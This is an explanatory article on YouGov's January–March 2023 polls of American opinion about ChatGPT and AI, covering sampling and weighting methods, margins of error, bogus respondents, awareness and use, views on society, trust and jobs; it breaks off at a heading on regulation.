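# American opinion on AI in YouGov polls, January to March 2023

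## How YouGov polled Americans about AI in early 2023

YouGov is a polling company that interviews people online. It began in Britain in 2000 and expanded to the United States in 2006, according to YouGov's *Methodology*, its public account of its American work. In late January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, YouGov began asking Americans what they knew about ChatGPT and what they expected from artificial intelligence. Further polls in March and April covered jobs, regulation and the fear that AI might end human life. The polls record American opinion at a time when few people had used a chatbot and just over half had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT. The reliability of the results depends on when YouGov did the interviews and how it turned volunteers into a national sample.

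### The calendar

Public attention to AI grew quickly that winter. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, as Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) notes. Microsoft then built the technology into its search engine, Bing, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, a call to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The table shows these events alongside YouGov's fieldwork dates, the days when it conducted interviews.

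| Date | Event or fieldwork |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 24–27 January 2023 | YouGov fieldwork: the ChatGPT poll |
| 26–30 January | YouGov fieldwork |
| February | Microsoft and Google present the Bing and Bard chatbots |
| 9–13 March | YouGov fieldwork |
| 13–16 March | YouGov fieldwork |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
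| 3 April | YouGov fieldwork: a one-day question on a pause |
| 7–11 April | YouGov fieldwork |

The January polls came before the Bing chatbot and Bard. One March poll ended the day before GPT-4 was released and the next was under way when it came out, so neither is good evidence of how people reacted to it. Searches found no one-off YouGov question on AI from February or late March, but the company publishes such questions on most weekdays, so the searches could have missed one. When Google unveiled Bard, YouGov covered the news with figures from Profiles, its standing database of consumers' habits and attitudes. In its article on the January results, YouGov also said it had asked ChatGPT for ideas on tech-industry policies to include in a poll.

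### From volunteers to a national sample

The January ChatGPT poll surveyed 1,000 adult citizens, and its results file, YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023), lists the steps used to produce the percentages. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to take surveys rather than being picked at random from the population. YouGov recruits panelists through advertising and partnerships with websites, and any adult living in the United States may join. New members confirm an email address and give their demographic details. They earn points for each survey, which they can exchange for small sums of money.

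YouGov's panel members are volunteers, so a plain count of their answers would describe the panel rather than the country. To correct for this, YouGov uses sample matching. It first draws a random target sample from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large Census Bureau survey. It stratifies the draw by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, which means it draws separately within groups so that each has its proper share. It then looks for a panel member to interview in place of each person in the target sample.

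YouGov (2026) describes that search in a technical note on later surveys that used the same 2019 census file. For every characteristic *k*, such as age or education, a function *d* measures the gap between a target person *x* and a panel member *y*. The total distance is a weighted sum of the gaps:

D(x, y) = Σ wₖ · dₖ(xₖ, yₖ)

A large *w* forces a nearly exact match on that characteristic. If the record describes a 52-year-old white woman in Ohio who has two years of college and is registered to vote, the available respondent with the smallest D takes her place, even if that respondent is 50 and lives in Indiana. YouGov had more than 150,000 respondents to choose from for the study that the note accompanies.

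YouGov then weighted the responses, counting some people more and others less, to correct the remaining mismatches between the sample and the population. In January it weighted by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in the 2020 election, and party. For party, it used each person's most recent answer from before 15 March 2022. It set the totals to the estimated split at that date, 33% Democratic and 28% Republican. Using these older answers keeps the weighting from erasing later shifts in party loyalty. The weights ranged from 0.134 to 6.034, with a mean of 1, so the respondent with the largest weight counted about 45 times as much as the one with the smallest.

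YouGov (2023) used a simpler process for the question of 3 April, which it put to 20,810 adults in a single day as one of its Daily Questions. It weights responses to these questions by age, gender, race, education and party, but not by past vote. Visitors to the website can also answer, but YouGov excludes their answers from the final figures. With so many respondents, chance error falls below one percentage point, but the large sample does not reduce any bias in the panel.

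### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which chance alone is likely to move a result, at 95% confidence. In a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.25/n, and pollsters publish the margin for that worst case. Unequal weights make it wider, since a sample in which a few people count heavily behaves like a smaller sample. The usual approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + s², where *s* is the standard deviation of weights whose mean is 1. In the January poll *s* was 0.64:

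1 + 0.64² = 1.41

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/1000 × 1.41) = 0.037

YouGov published a margin of error of 3.7 points for the poll. With equal weights the margin would have been 3.1 points, so weighting reduced the poll's precision as much as losing about 290 of its 1,000 interviews would have.

The published figure applies only to the whole sample. If the weights vary as much within a group as they do overall, the same formula gives these margins for smaller numbers of people:

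| People answering | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (full sample) | ±3.7 points |
| 466 (those who had heard of ChatGPT) | ±5.4 points |
| 100 | ±11.6 points |
| 36 | ±19.4 points |

Some groups in YouGov's crosstabs, the tables that split a result by age, party, income and so on, are as small as 36 people. In the January file, the highest rate of ChatGPT use is 22%, among Hispanic respondents who had heard of the program, compared with 12% of all respondents who had heard of it. The 22% is based on only 36 respondents, so its margin of error is about 16 points, giving a plausible range of 6% to 38%. The apparent lead of Hispanic Americans could easily be due to chance in who answered.

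### Errors outside the margin

These calculations treat the sample as if it were random. For a matched sample, that is justified only under an assumption statisticians call ignorability, which is that people inside and outside the panel who share the same matching characteristics would, on average, answer alike. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on many characteristics. The assumption is harder to defend for polls about technology. YouGov's technical note gives computer use as an example of something it could never match on, because every panelist has some experience with computers.

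Lack of internet access explains little of any bias in the sample, since more than 95% of Americans have it. A more likely source is that people who take online surveys for points also try new software sooner than others of the same age, education and politics. In January, 23% of respondents used AI tools at least somewhat often, and 30% of those users thought AI text generation would be good for society, compared with 13% of the whole sample. If the true share of such users were ten points lower, at 13%, the overall "good for society" figure would fall only to roughly 11%. Overrepresenting early adopters would therefore distort YouGov's estimates of AI use far more than its estimates of opinion about AI.

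Careless and dishonest answers are a separate problem. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization that recruits its own panel by mail from randomly chosen home addresses, has studied "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward. In a 2022 experiment, its researchers asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Of those under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic, though the true share rounds to zero. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that result and a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same words to its own panel, 3% agreed. Both polls used an agree/disagree format, so the format can't explain the gap, but it may have contributed to the false answers through acquiescence,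 the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement.

YouGov conducted the December poll for *The Economist*, and Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls its result almost certainly wrong. The political scientist John Sides, who uses YouGov's samples in research, defends the company in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (2024). He points out that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election and that YouGov ranks among the best pollsters of either kind. He accepts that findings about small groups on sensitive subjects need extra care. The election record is weaker evidence about chatbot polls than about election polls, because YouGov weights by past vote, which strongly predicts present vote, and none of its weighting variables predicts ChatGPT use nearly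 as well.

YouGov defends its polling on the grounds that it owns its panel and can follow each member over time, while other firms buy respondents from outside suppliers. It removes people who answer too fast, contradict themselves or keep choosing the same option, and it checks devices and locations. These defenses have failed at least once. In 2024 YouGov ran a survey for the Bible Society, a British charity, that appeared to show monthly churchgoing up from 8% to 12% since 2018, with a rise among the young. After outside scrutiny, including from Pew, YouGov re-examined the data and found enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points. Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’* (2026) reported the company's apology on 26 March 2026. YouGov said it had not used some of its anti-fraud tools in the best way, while the Bible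 Society said, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, that the company had not properly activated them. The survey was British and later than the AI polls, so it cannot show how many bogus respondents YouGov's American panel held in early 2023, but it does show that owning a panel does not always keep them out.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, gives the fullest measurement of the problem, though with another supplier's respondents. The study tested 11,114 opt-in respondents from Lucid, an online marketplace for survey-takers, in November 2024. Eighteen percent failed at least one trap question, for instance by claiming to have visited the International Space Station. Mercer also showed answer options in one order to half the sample and in reverse to the other half. An option gained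 seven points on average when it came first, and twelve among Hispanic respondents. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the average gain to three points. According to Mercer, the usual checks for speed and repeated answers, which YouGov also relies on, miss most bogus respondents. The errors may differ in size on YouGov's panel, but the pattern probably holds there too, and the January crosstab is the kind of result it affects, because it reports a rare behavior among a small group of Hispanic respondents.

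Courtney Kennedy, then Pew Research Center's head of methods, says in the center's *Q&A* that opt-in and random-sample polls may give similar results when the aim is to measure what all adults think about a topic. Most of YouGov's AI questions had that aim.

Since 2025, survey researchers have also worried that AI programs are filling in questionnaires. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that language models can rig online polls (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey firm Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and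 Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues reply in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that an AI program's ability to finish one survey does not show that it can keep up a believable account on a managed panel for months. Two of the five authors work for Prolific or have advised it. The dispute has little bearing on the polls of early 2023, because the ChatGPT of that winter could write text but could not click through a web survey by itself. It does matter when comparing those polls with recent ones.

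### A baseline from before ChatGPT

YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about 16 new technologies, from lab-grown meat to brain implants, on 20–25 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's launch. It ranked the technologies by promise. For each one, YouGov averaged the shares of people who expected it to spread, thought it good for society and wanted government investment in it, then multiplied that average by the share who had heard of it. AI came second, behind 3D printing. YouGov repeated most of the questions on 19–23 April 2023, four weeks after the pause letter.

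| Artificial intelligence | April 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about it | 27% | 41% |
| Have heard at least a little | 85% | 90% |
| Likely to become widespread* | 69% | 77% |
| Good for society if widespread* | 43% | 37% |
| Bad for society if widespread* | 30% | 33% |

*Among those who had heard of AI.

The 69% in YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2022) is based on 843 people, and the 77% in YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023) on roughly 890. Chance could produce a difference of about 4.6 points between two such samples, so the eight-point rise is probably real. The six-point fall in "good for society" is only slightly more than the five or so points that chance could produce on that question. YouGov also changed its procedure between the two polls, matching to the 2019 census survey instead of the 2018 one and weighting by party instead of interest in news.

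The other fifteen technologies provide a check on that change, because a different kind of sample would have affected their results too. Expectations of spread rose for many of them, including by ten points for both quantum computing and blockchain, so AI's eight-point gain was not unusual. But opinion of AI's value to society fell by six points, while twelve of the other technologies gained on that question, two did not change and artificial organs fell by one point.

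## Awareness, use and trust in January 2023

In the poll of 24–27 January, YouGov described ChatGPT as an AI program that could write "human-like text" and asked how much people had heard about it. Thirteen percent answered "a lot", 34% "a little" and 54% "nothing at all" (figures are rounded). People who had read about ChatGPT but didn't remember its name might have recognized it from the description.

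Awareness varied widely between groups. The last column of the table comes from a separate question about AI tools in general.

| Group | Heard nothing about ChatGPT | Heard a lot | Use AI tools very or somewhat often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 13% | 23% |
| Men | 43% | 19% | 27% |
| Women | 64% | 7% | 19% |
| Age 18–29 | 43% | 15% | 38% |
| Age 30–44 | 46% | 17% | 36% |
| Age 45–64 | 56% | 11% | 12% |
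| Age 65 and over | 68% | 8% | 11% |
| Democrats | 49% | 18% | 30% |
| Independents | 58% | 11% | 18% |
| Republicans | 55% | 9% | 21% |
| Income under $50,000 | 61% | 8% | 18% |
| Income $50,000–100,000 | 53% | 13% | 26% |
| Income over $100,000 | 37% | 22% | 36% |

In the first column, the gaps between men and women, the youngest and oldest, and the richest and poorest are all more than twice what chance would usually produce. The six-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance, which can produce a nine-point difference between groups of this size. But Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to have heard a lot, and that difference is probably real.

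### How many had used it

YouGov asked about use only if people had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, which left 466 respondents. Of these, 12% chose "I've used it myself to generate text". Another 38% had seen text that the program had generated for someone else, 40% had neither used it nor seen anyone use it, and 9% were not sure. The 12% converts into a share of all adults and a number of people as follows:

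0.46 × 0.12 = 0.055, or about 6% of adults

466 × 0.12 ≈ 56 people

The count is approximate because the 12% is weighted. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of adults who had used ChatGPT was between about 4% and 7%. Careless answers could matter more. If ten people wrongly claimed to have used ChatGPT, they would make up nearly a fifth of the group.

YouGov also asked users to describe their experience in their own words. Some had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, to prepare for an interview or to translate into English, and one had asked it how to change a legal name. One user called it "creepy", and another predicted that it would "change everything". These quotations come from a pool of roughly 56 people, and YouGov published no count of the answers. The quotations are good evidence that people were already using ChatGPT in these ways, but not of how common any use or opinion was.

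Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 13% of men and 11% of women had used it, so most of the difference in use between the sexes came from a difference in awareness. Use was 15% and 17% in the two age groups under 45, 9% at 45–64, and 5% at 65 and over. It ranged from 9% in the lowest income group to 18% in the highest, a gap barely small enough to be due to chance. Use hardly differed by party.

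### What counts as an AI tool

Far more people said they used "artificial intelligence (AI) tools" than said they had used ChatGPT. Six percent used AI tools very often, 17% somewhat often and 29% not very often, while 32% never did and 16% were not sure. Even if every ChatGPT user were among the 23% who used AI tools very or somewhat often, about three-quarters of that group would never have used ChatGPT.

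These respondents must have had other software in mind. YouGov gave no definition or examples, so phone assistants, translation apps and film recommendations could all count. Monmouth University's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023), a telephone poll from the same week, found that 46% of adults used voice recognition such as Siri or Alexa at least once a week. Many of these users evidently didn't think of it as an AI tool, or didn't think weekly use counted as often.

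The question didn't define AI tools, so two people with identical habits could give opposite answers, and it partly measures what people know about their software. That probably explains why 16% could not say how often they used AI tools. The lack of a definition also makes trends harder to interpret, because people's idea of an AI tool can change while the wording stays the same. In May 2023, YouGov (2023) again found that about one in four people used AI tools at least somewhat often, although use of ChatGPT had grown considerably since January.

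YouGov's later questions gave clearer answer options. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 37% used AI tools at least weekly and 26% never did. Only 8% were not sure, half the January 2023 share, which suggests that the term had become more familiar. In a poll earlier that March, with options close to those of the original ChatGPT question, YouGov (2026) found that 22% used AI regularly, 43% had used it but not regularly, 17% had only seen it used, and 14% had done neither. Most of the growth in use from 6% to 65% must be real, though the later question covered every kind of AI tool.

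### Why other polls gave different figures

Other pollsters' figures for awareness of ChatGPT that quarter range from 38%, in Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023), to 60%, from Monmouth University. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) gives 58%. Estimates of use differ just as much. In one poll, 14% of registered voters had used ChatGPT (Rasmussen, 2023, *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for March 1, 2023*). Six weeks after that poll, the figure was 24% (Rasmussen, 2023, *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for April 11, 2023*). RMG Research did the interviews for both.

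| Poll | Fieldwork in 2023 | Sample | Awareness | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 24–27 January | 1,000 adult citizens, online | 46% at least a little | 6% had generated text |
| Monmouth University | 26–30 January | 805 adults, by telephone | 60% yes | – |
| RMG Research for Rasmussen | 16–17 February | 1,000 registered voters, online | – | 14% had ever used it |
| Pew Research Center | 13–19 March | 10,701 adults, online | 58% at least a little | 14% for fun, learning or work |
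| Marist Poll | 20–23 March | 1,327 adults | 38% a good amount or more | 15% had an account |
| RMG Research for Rasmussen | 28–29 March | 1,000 registered voters, online | – | 24% had used it |

Monmouth's fieldwork overlapped with YouGov's, so timing can't explain a 14-point difference in awareness, and chance would account for about seven points at most. The wording probably explains most of it. Monmouth asked whether people had heard about "A.I. products – such as ChatGPT" that can hold conversations and "write entire essays based on just a few prompts from humans", so anyone who had heard of any such program could truthfully say yes. Monmouth also accepted only yes or no. People who faintly remembered a headline might say yes to that question but choose "nothing at all" when asked how much they have heard.

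Monmouth's respondents had also just answered five other questions about AI, including one on how much they had read or heard about recent developments. Those questions could have influenced their later answers, which is known as an order effect. Respondents were also speaking to a live interviewer, and people may be less willing to admit ignorance to a person than on a screen. The difference in samples should have worked the other way, since YouGov's online panelists should, if anything, know more about chatbots than Monmouth's random sample.

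A March poll of voters by Change Research (2023) described the products in nearly the same words as Monmouth but asked how familiar people were with them. Only 38% said they were familiar, and 7% very familiar, which shows how much the verb in the question affects the answers.

Pew provides the best comparison over time because it asked how much people had heard about ChatGPT, "an artificial intelligence (AI) program used to create text", and offered the same three answers as YouGov. According to Pew Research Center (2023), 18% had heard a lot, 39% a little and 42% nothing at all. Awareness had therefore risen about 12 points in seven weeks, a period that included the Bing and Bard announcements and the release of GPT-4.

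One March poll does not fit that rise. Kacholia's *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* reports a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress in which 55% of voters had heard nothing at all and 10% had heard a lot. These figures are almost the same as YouGov's in January, even though voters tend to follow the news more closely than other adults. Awareness very likely grew between January and March, but it is uncertain by how much.

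Marist's figure is low mostly because of its answer scale. The poll offered four answers, from "a great deal" to "nothing at all", and its 38% combines the top two, which leaves out people who had heard "a little". The YouGov and Pew figures include them.

Pew and Marist found similar rates of ChatGPT use, at 14% and 15%. In YouGov's January poll, 12% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it. If that share had stayed the same, the rise in awareness would have brought overall use to only 7%. Pew's results imply that the share had risen to about 24%. Some of that increase must reflect new users. The rest may come from YouGov's narrower wording, because someone who had only asked ChatGPT a question might not say they had used it "to generate text".

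The 24% from late March is too high for the whole adult population. Pew Research Center's *Americans' use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) reports only 18% in July 2023 and 23% in February 2024. RMG polled registered voters who take surveys online, and at least in February it asked all of them about using ChatGPT, even those who had not heard of it. That gives careless respondents more chances to say they had used it.

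### Good or bad for society

YouGov also asked whether "advancements in AI-based text generation" would "overall be a good or a bad thing for society". Thirteen percent said good, 36% bad and 23% neither, and 28% were not sure. YouGov asked all respondents, including the majority who knew nothing about ChatGPT, so many answers are first reactions to a short description.

About a fifth of people under 45 expected text generation to be good for society, compared with 9% of those aged 45–64 and 5% of those 65 and over. The share who said "bad" rose from 27% among the under-30s to 48% among the oldest group. Democrats (18%) and Republicans (16%) were about equally likely to say "good", but 48% of Republicans said "bad", compared with 27% of Democrats. Independents were the least likely to say "good" (6%) and the most likely to be unsure (36%).

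The widest gap was between people who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 30% of whom said "good", and people who never used them, 4% of whom did. Age explains only a small part of this gap. If opinion depended on age alone, about 16% of the frequent users and 12% of the people who never used AI tools would have said "good". The poll can't show whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who already like it are more likely to use it.

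Americans were about as pessimistic about AI in January 2023 as they had been in 2015. In Monmouth's January poll, 9% expected artificial intelligence to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 46% expected equal amounts of both. In 2015, the results were 11%, 42% and 43%. When another firm asked the same question in 1987, 20% expected more good than harm.

YouGov repeated its question on 20–23 May 2023. The share answering "good" rose to 19%, a larger increase than chance would explain, while the share answering "bad" barely changed, at 34%. Among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often, "good" rose from 30% to 52%. Among everyone else it was about 8% both times, so nearly all the improvement came from the quarter of the public who used AI most. Some people in that group may have changed their minds, or chatbot enthusiasts may have replaced people in it who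 had been thinking of phone assistants.

A differently worded question that same month got a more favorable result. Verasight's *Fewer than a third think ChatGPT is good for society* (2023) asked people to agree or disagree that ChatGPT is beneficial for society. Twenty-nine percent agreed, 22% disagreed and 49% did neither. The statement mentioned only a benefit, so people's tendency to agree with statements may have raised the share who agreed.

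YouGov's later surveys asked about the effects of AI as a whole, so their figures do not continue the series from 2023.

| Fieldwork | Question | Positive or good | Negative or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Text generation: good or bad | 13% | 36% |
| May 2023 | Text generation: good or bad | 19% | 34% |
| December 2024 | AI: very positive to very negative | – | 34% |
| March 2025 | AI: very positive to very negative | – | 40% |
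| June 2025 | AI: very positive to very negative | 26% | 47% |
| March 2026 | AI: entirely positive to entirely negative | 16% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | AI: very positive to very negative | 31% | 46% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from YouGov (2025), and the increase in negative answers between December 2024 and June 2025 is too large to be due to chance. The two polls from spring 2026 show how much the answer options can affect a result. They were less than a month apart, but the share expecting positive effects was 16% in the first and 31% in the second. The first offered "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose, while the second offered "neither positive nor negative", which 17% chose. Gallup (2026) reports a different trend, with attitudes improving for two years before becoming less positive in 2026.

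Regular users have remained AI's main supporters. In March 2026, 39% of them expected AI to have positive effects on society and 26% expected negative ones. Among people who had used AI but did not use it regularly, the figures were 14% and 51%. This second group is much larger, which helps explain why opinion didn't improve as AI use spread.

### Trust in machine judgment

In its January polls, YouGov did not ask directly whether people trusted AI. The closest question, from a separate set about the technology industry with the same dates and weights as the ChatGPT poll, was how concerned people were about "the use of artificial intelligence in decision-making processes". Forty percent were very concerned, 38% somewhat concerned, 16% not very concerned and 6% not at all concerned. YouGov offered no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to choose a level of concern or skip the question.

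AI ranked 11th of 20 worries about technology in that survey by the share of people who were very concerned, well behind election interference (52%), misinformation on social media (51%) and privacy (50%). About half of people aged 45 and over were very concerned about AI in decision-making, compared with 27% of younger adults. Older people were also twice as likely as younger ones to be very concerned about privacy, so the age gap probably reflects attitudes to technology in general.

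Early in 2023, YouGov reported responses to broader statements about AI from its Profiles database. It found that 71% of Americans agreed they must pay attention so that AI's development "doesn't get out of hand", 58% that AI would help humans with most daily tasks in the future, and 45% that it was "just the next step in evolution". These views are compatible. Asking people whether they agree with a statement may have inflated each figure. YouGov also collects Profiles data continuously, so the answers have no single fieldwork date.

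The most detailed evidence on moral judgment comes from two YouGov polls of 2,000 people in all, conducted on 17–21 November 2022, just before ChatGPT's launch. YouGov published the results in April 2023, in an article about AI in courtrooms, hiring and the military. Overall, 54% of Americans said AI could not learn to be moral and 22% said it could. Republicans (65%) were more doubtful than Democrats (52%) and independents (49%).

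Most people also preferred human decision-makers. When asked who would be the better judge in court, 56% chose a person, 19% chose a robot and 9% preferred neither. For screening résumés, 56% chose a person and 24% a robot. The wording probably favored the person, because it contrasted "a person who can use their emotion and instinct" with "an AI robot that works purely on processing data". The word "robot" also suggests something stranger than a résumé screener, which is ordinary office software.

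Most respondents (58%) said it would be morally unacceptable for a military AI robot to be able to decide whether to kill someone, while 21% found it acceptable. Among current and former military personnel, 37% found it acceptable, compared with 15% of people with family members who had served. People objected much less to automation that involved no such judgment, with 14% saying that automating factory jobs was never morally acceptable.

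In a poll of 25–27 July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. The change from 54% in 2022 to 73% does not necessarily show growing distrust, because YouGov asked in 2022 what AI could ever learn and in 2026 whether people trusted it to decide. Someone can believe that a machine could learn morality and still not trust the ones that exist.

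Changing the answer scale also makes a large difference. In the survey that ended on 2 April 2026, people could choose between four degrees of trust, and 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, about twice the July figure. The share who trusted it not much or not at all was 64%, compared with 67% in June 2025, so this measure shows no clear change over nine months.

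The 2022 party difference has not lasted in newer questions. In April 2026, 27% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of trust in AI's ethical decisions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. YouGov (2026) found in a February poll that Republicans trusted AI overall more than Democrats did, although most people in both parties had little or no trust in it.

People trust AI more to supply facts than to make moral decisions. In April 2026, 47% had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, and 45% had little or none. In a March 2023 Marist poll, 30% trusted products like ChatGPT to provide accurate information and 68% did not. The change of pollster and wording may explain some of the difference, but it is large enough to suggest that confidence in AI's accuracy has grown since the first months of ChatGPT.

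## Jobs and regulation, January to March 2023

In the January ChatGPT poll, YouGov also asked whether advancements in AI would "overall lead to there being more jobs for people or fewer jobs". Twenty-one percent of Americans expected somewhat fewer jobs and 24% many fewer, a total of 45% or 46% depending on rounding. Fourteen percent expected more jobs, 17% expected no change and 23% were not sure.

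| Group | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Men | 40% | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Women | 51% | 10% | 13% | 27% |
| Age 18–29 | 34% | 21% | 17% | 29% |
| Age 30–44 | 41% | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| Age 45–64 | 52% | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Age 65 and over | 51% | 13% | 14% | 22% |
| Democrats | 43% | 17% | 19% | 21% |
| Independents | 43% | 11% | 18% | 27% |
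| Republicans | 52% | 15% | 14% | 19% |

The differences by age and sex are larger than chance would usually produce, but the nine-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is not. The divide was clearer by past vote, with YouGov reporting that 35% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 expected many fewer jobs, compared with 22% of Joe Biden's voters.

Many people who expected job losses were not especially worried about them. In the technology survey from the same days, 32% were very concerned about "the loss of jobs due to automation", 38% were somewhat concerned, 20% not very concerned and 10% not at all. Fourteen of the 20 worries on the list had a larger share of very concerned people, including outsourcing technology jobs to other countries (41%). Each respondent saw only 15 of the 20 worries (Orth, 2023, *What concerns Americans about the future of the U.S. tech industry?*),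 so about 750 people rated each one. Earlier in that survey, YouGov asked about recent layoffs at technology companies, which should have increased concern about jobs if it affected the answers at all.

### The March jobs poll

YouGov asked about jobs again in March, interviewing two samples of 1,000 adult citizens on 9–13 and 13–16 March. Each respondent said whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs in ten occupations chosen at random from 20, so about 1,000 people rated each occupation. For all 20, more people expected a decrease than an increase. The share expecting a decrease was highest for manufacturing, customer service and retail sales, and the share expecting an increase was highest for computer programming, data science and engineering.

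In another survey that month, of 1,504 adults, only 14% expected AI to outperform humans in customer service within five years, and 12% in retail. YouGov's *How Americans foresee the impact of AI on job roles* lists technical support first, at 27%, followed by accounting at 24%. Many people apparently expected employers to replace shop and call-center workers with AI that did the work no better, presumably because it would cost less.

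A poll of 1,326 voters by Change Research got a more hopeful answer about programmers. Clermont (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Survey Results*, reports whether voters expected AI's impact on each profession to be positive or negative:

| Profession | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 52% | 39% |
| Doctors | 40% | 41% |
| Graphic designers | 39% | 49% |
| Teachers | 27% | 59% |
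| Writers | 26% | 56% |
| Factory workers | 16% | 63% |

The two polls had similar results for factories but not for programming, probably because YouGov asked only about the number of jobs. A voter who thinks AI will make programmers more productive could call its impact positive and still expect companies to hire fewer programmers.

YouGov also asked workers how AI would affect the number of jobs in their own industry. Twenty-nine percent expected a decrease, 12% an increase and 42% no effect, which leaves about 17% unsure. Younger workers and those with postgraduate degrees were somewhat more likely to expect an increase. RCR Wireless reports 20% for an increase and 27% for a decrease, but presents these figures as opinions about whether a postgraduate degree improves job prospects. Judging by YouGov's own description, they are more likely the answers of workers who hold such a degree.

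Workers who expected a change explained why in their own words. A graphic designer thought all creative jobs were endangered, a cashier cited self-checkouts, and a postal worker cited machines that weigh parcels and sell stamps. But a healthcare worker said that new computer programs always required more staff, and a software developer expected jobs to increase at first and then decline once the systems were in place. The cashier and the postal worker described automation that existed long before ChatGPT, so some of the 29% were probably thinking about machines in general.

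### Expected effects on businesses

For businesses more broadly, people were more likely to expect increases than decreases in productivity, innovation and the automation of routine tasks. They expected job opportunities, worker satisfaction and customer satisfaction to fall. They also expected companies' operating costs to fall and customers' costs to rise. YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024) gives percentages from a poll on 15–18 March 2024, when opinion on all eight effects leaned the same way as in 2023.

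| Expected effect of AI, March 2024 | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine tasks | 56% | 9% |
| Workplace monitoring of employees | 51% | 10% |
| Business profits | 49% | 10% |
| Productivity | 43% | 17% |
| Customer costs | 32% | 21% |
| Operating costs | 22% | 38% |
| Worker satisfaction | 17% | 38% |
| Job opportunities | 13% | 56% |
| Workers' hours | 9% | 55% |
| Workers' pay | 8% | 51% |

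Most of these answers describe a gain for employers at the expense of workers and customers. Similarly, 61% of voters in a 2023 Change Research poll saw corporate AI projects as more of an effort to eliminate jobs, while 20% saw them as more of an effort to serve customers better. Expectations of higher productivity may have faded since then. In spring 2026, 32% thought AI would increase the average productivity of American workers and 31% thought it would decrease it, though the question was worded differently.

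### Why the March poll cannot measure GPT-4's effect

GPT-4 came out while YouGov was interviewing the second of two samples, but YouGov published only combined results, so readers can't compare the samples. Separate results would still show little about GPT-4's effect on opinion, because many people in the second sample had probably not heard of it when they answered. Each sample also included only about 500 workers, and chance alone can produce a difference of about seven points between groups of that size. A larger difference could have come from other news that week.

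### Jobs in general and one's own industry

The drop from about 45% expecting fewer jobs in January to 29% in March does not show that people became more optimistic. In January YouGov asked all adults, including retired people, about jobs in general. In March it asked only workers, and only about their own industry. Both results could be accurate forecasts. If AI cut jobs only in industries that employ 29% of workers, the total number of jobs could fall while the other 71% saw no losses in theirs.

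Polls with questions about both jobs in general and respondents' own job or industry found a similar gap. In the Change Research poll, 60% of voters expected AI to have a negative effect on the availability of good-paying jobs in their area, while 34% expected a negative effect on their own job. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), conducted 1–5 June, found that 54% of adults expected fewer jobs in the United States and 33% of workers expected fewer in their industry. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), conducted from 31 March to 2 April, the figures were 64% and 41%.

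Part of the gap may come from workers' confidence in their own skills. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 70% of workers said AI definitely or probably could not do their job as well as they could. Only 56% said the same about most other people's jobs.

The answer options also affect how pessimistic the public appears. Gallup found in May 2023 that 75% of adults expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs over the next ten years, 21 points more than YouGov found in June. Gallup's published answers add up to 100% without a "not sure" group, whereas 20% of YouGov's respondents were unsure. Leaving those people out gives:

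0.54 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.675, or about 68%

That removes roughly two-thirds of the difference. The ten-year horizon and the different panel may explain the rest.

### Regulating the technology industry

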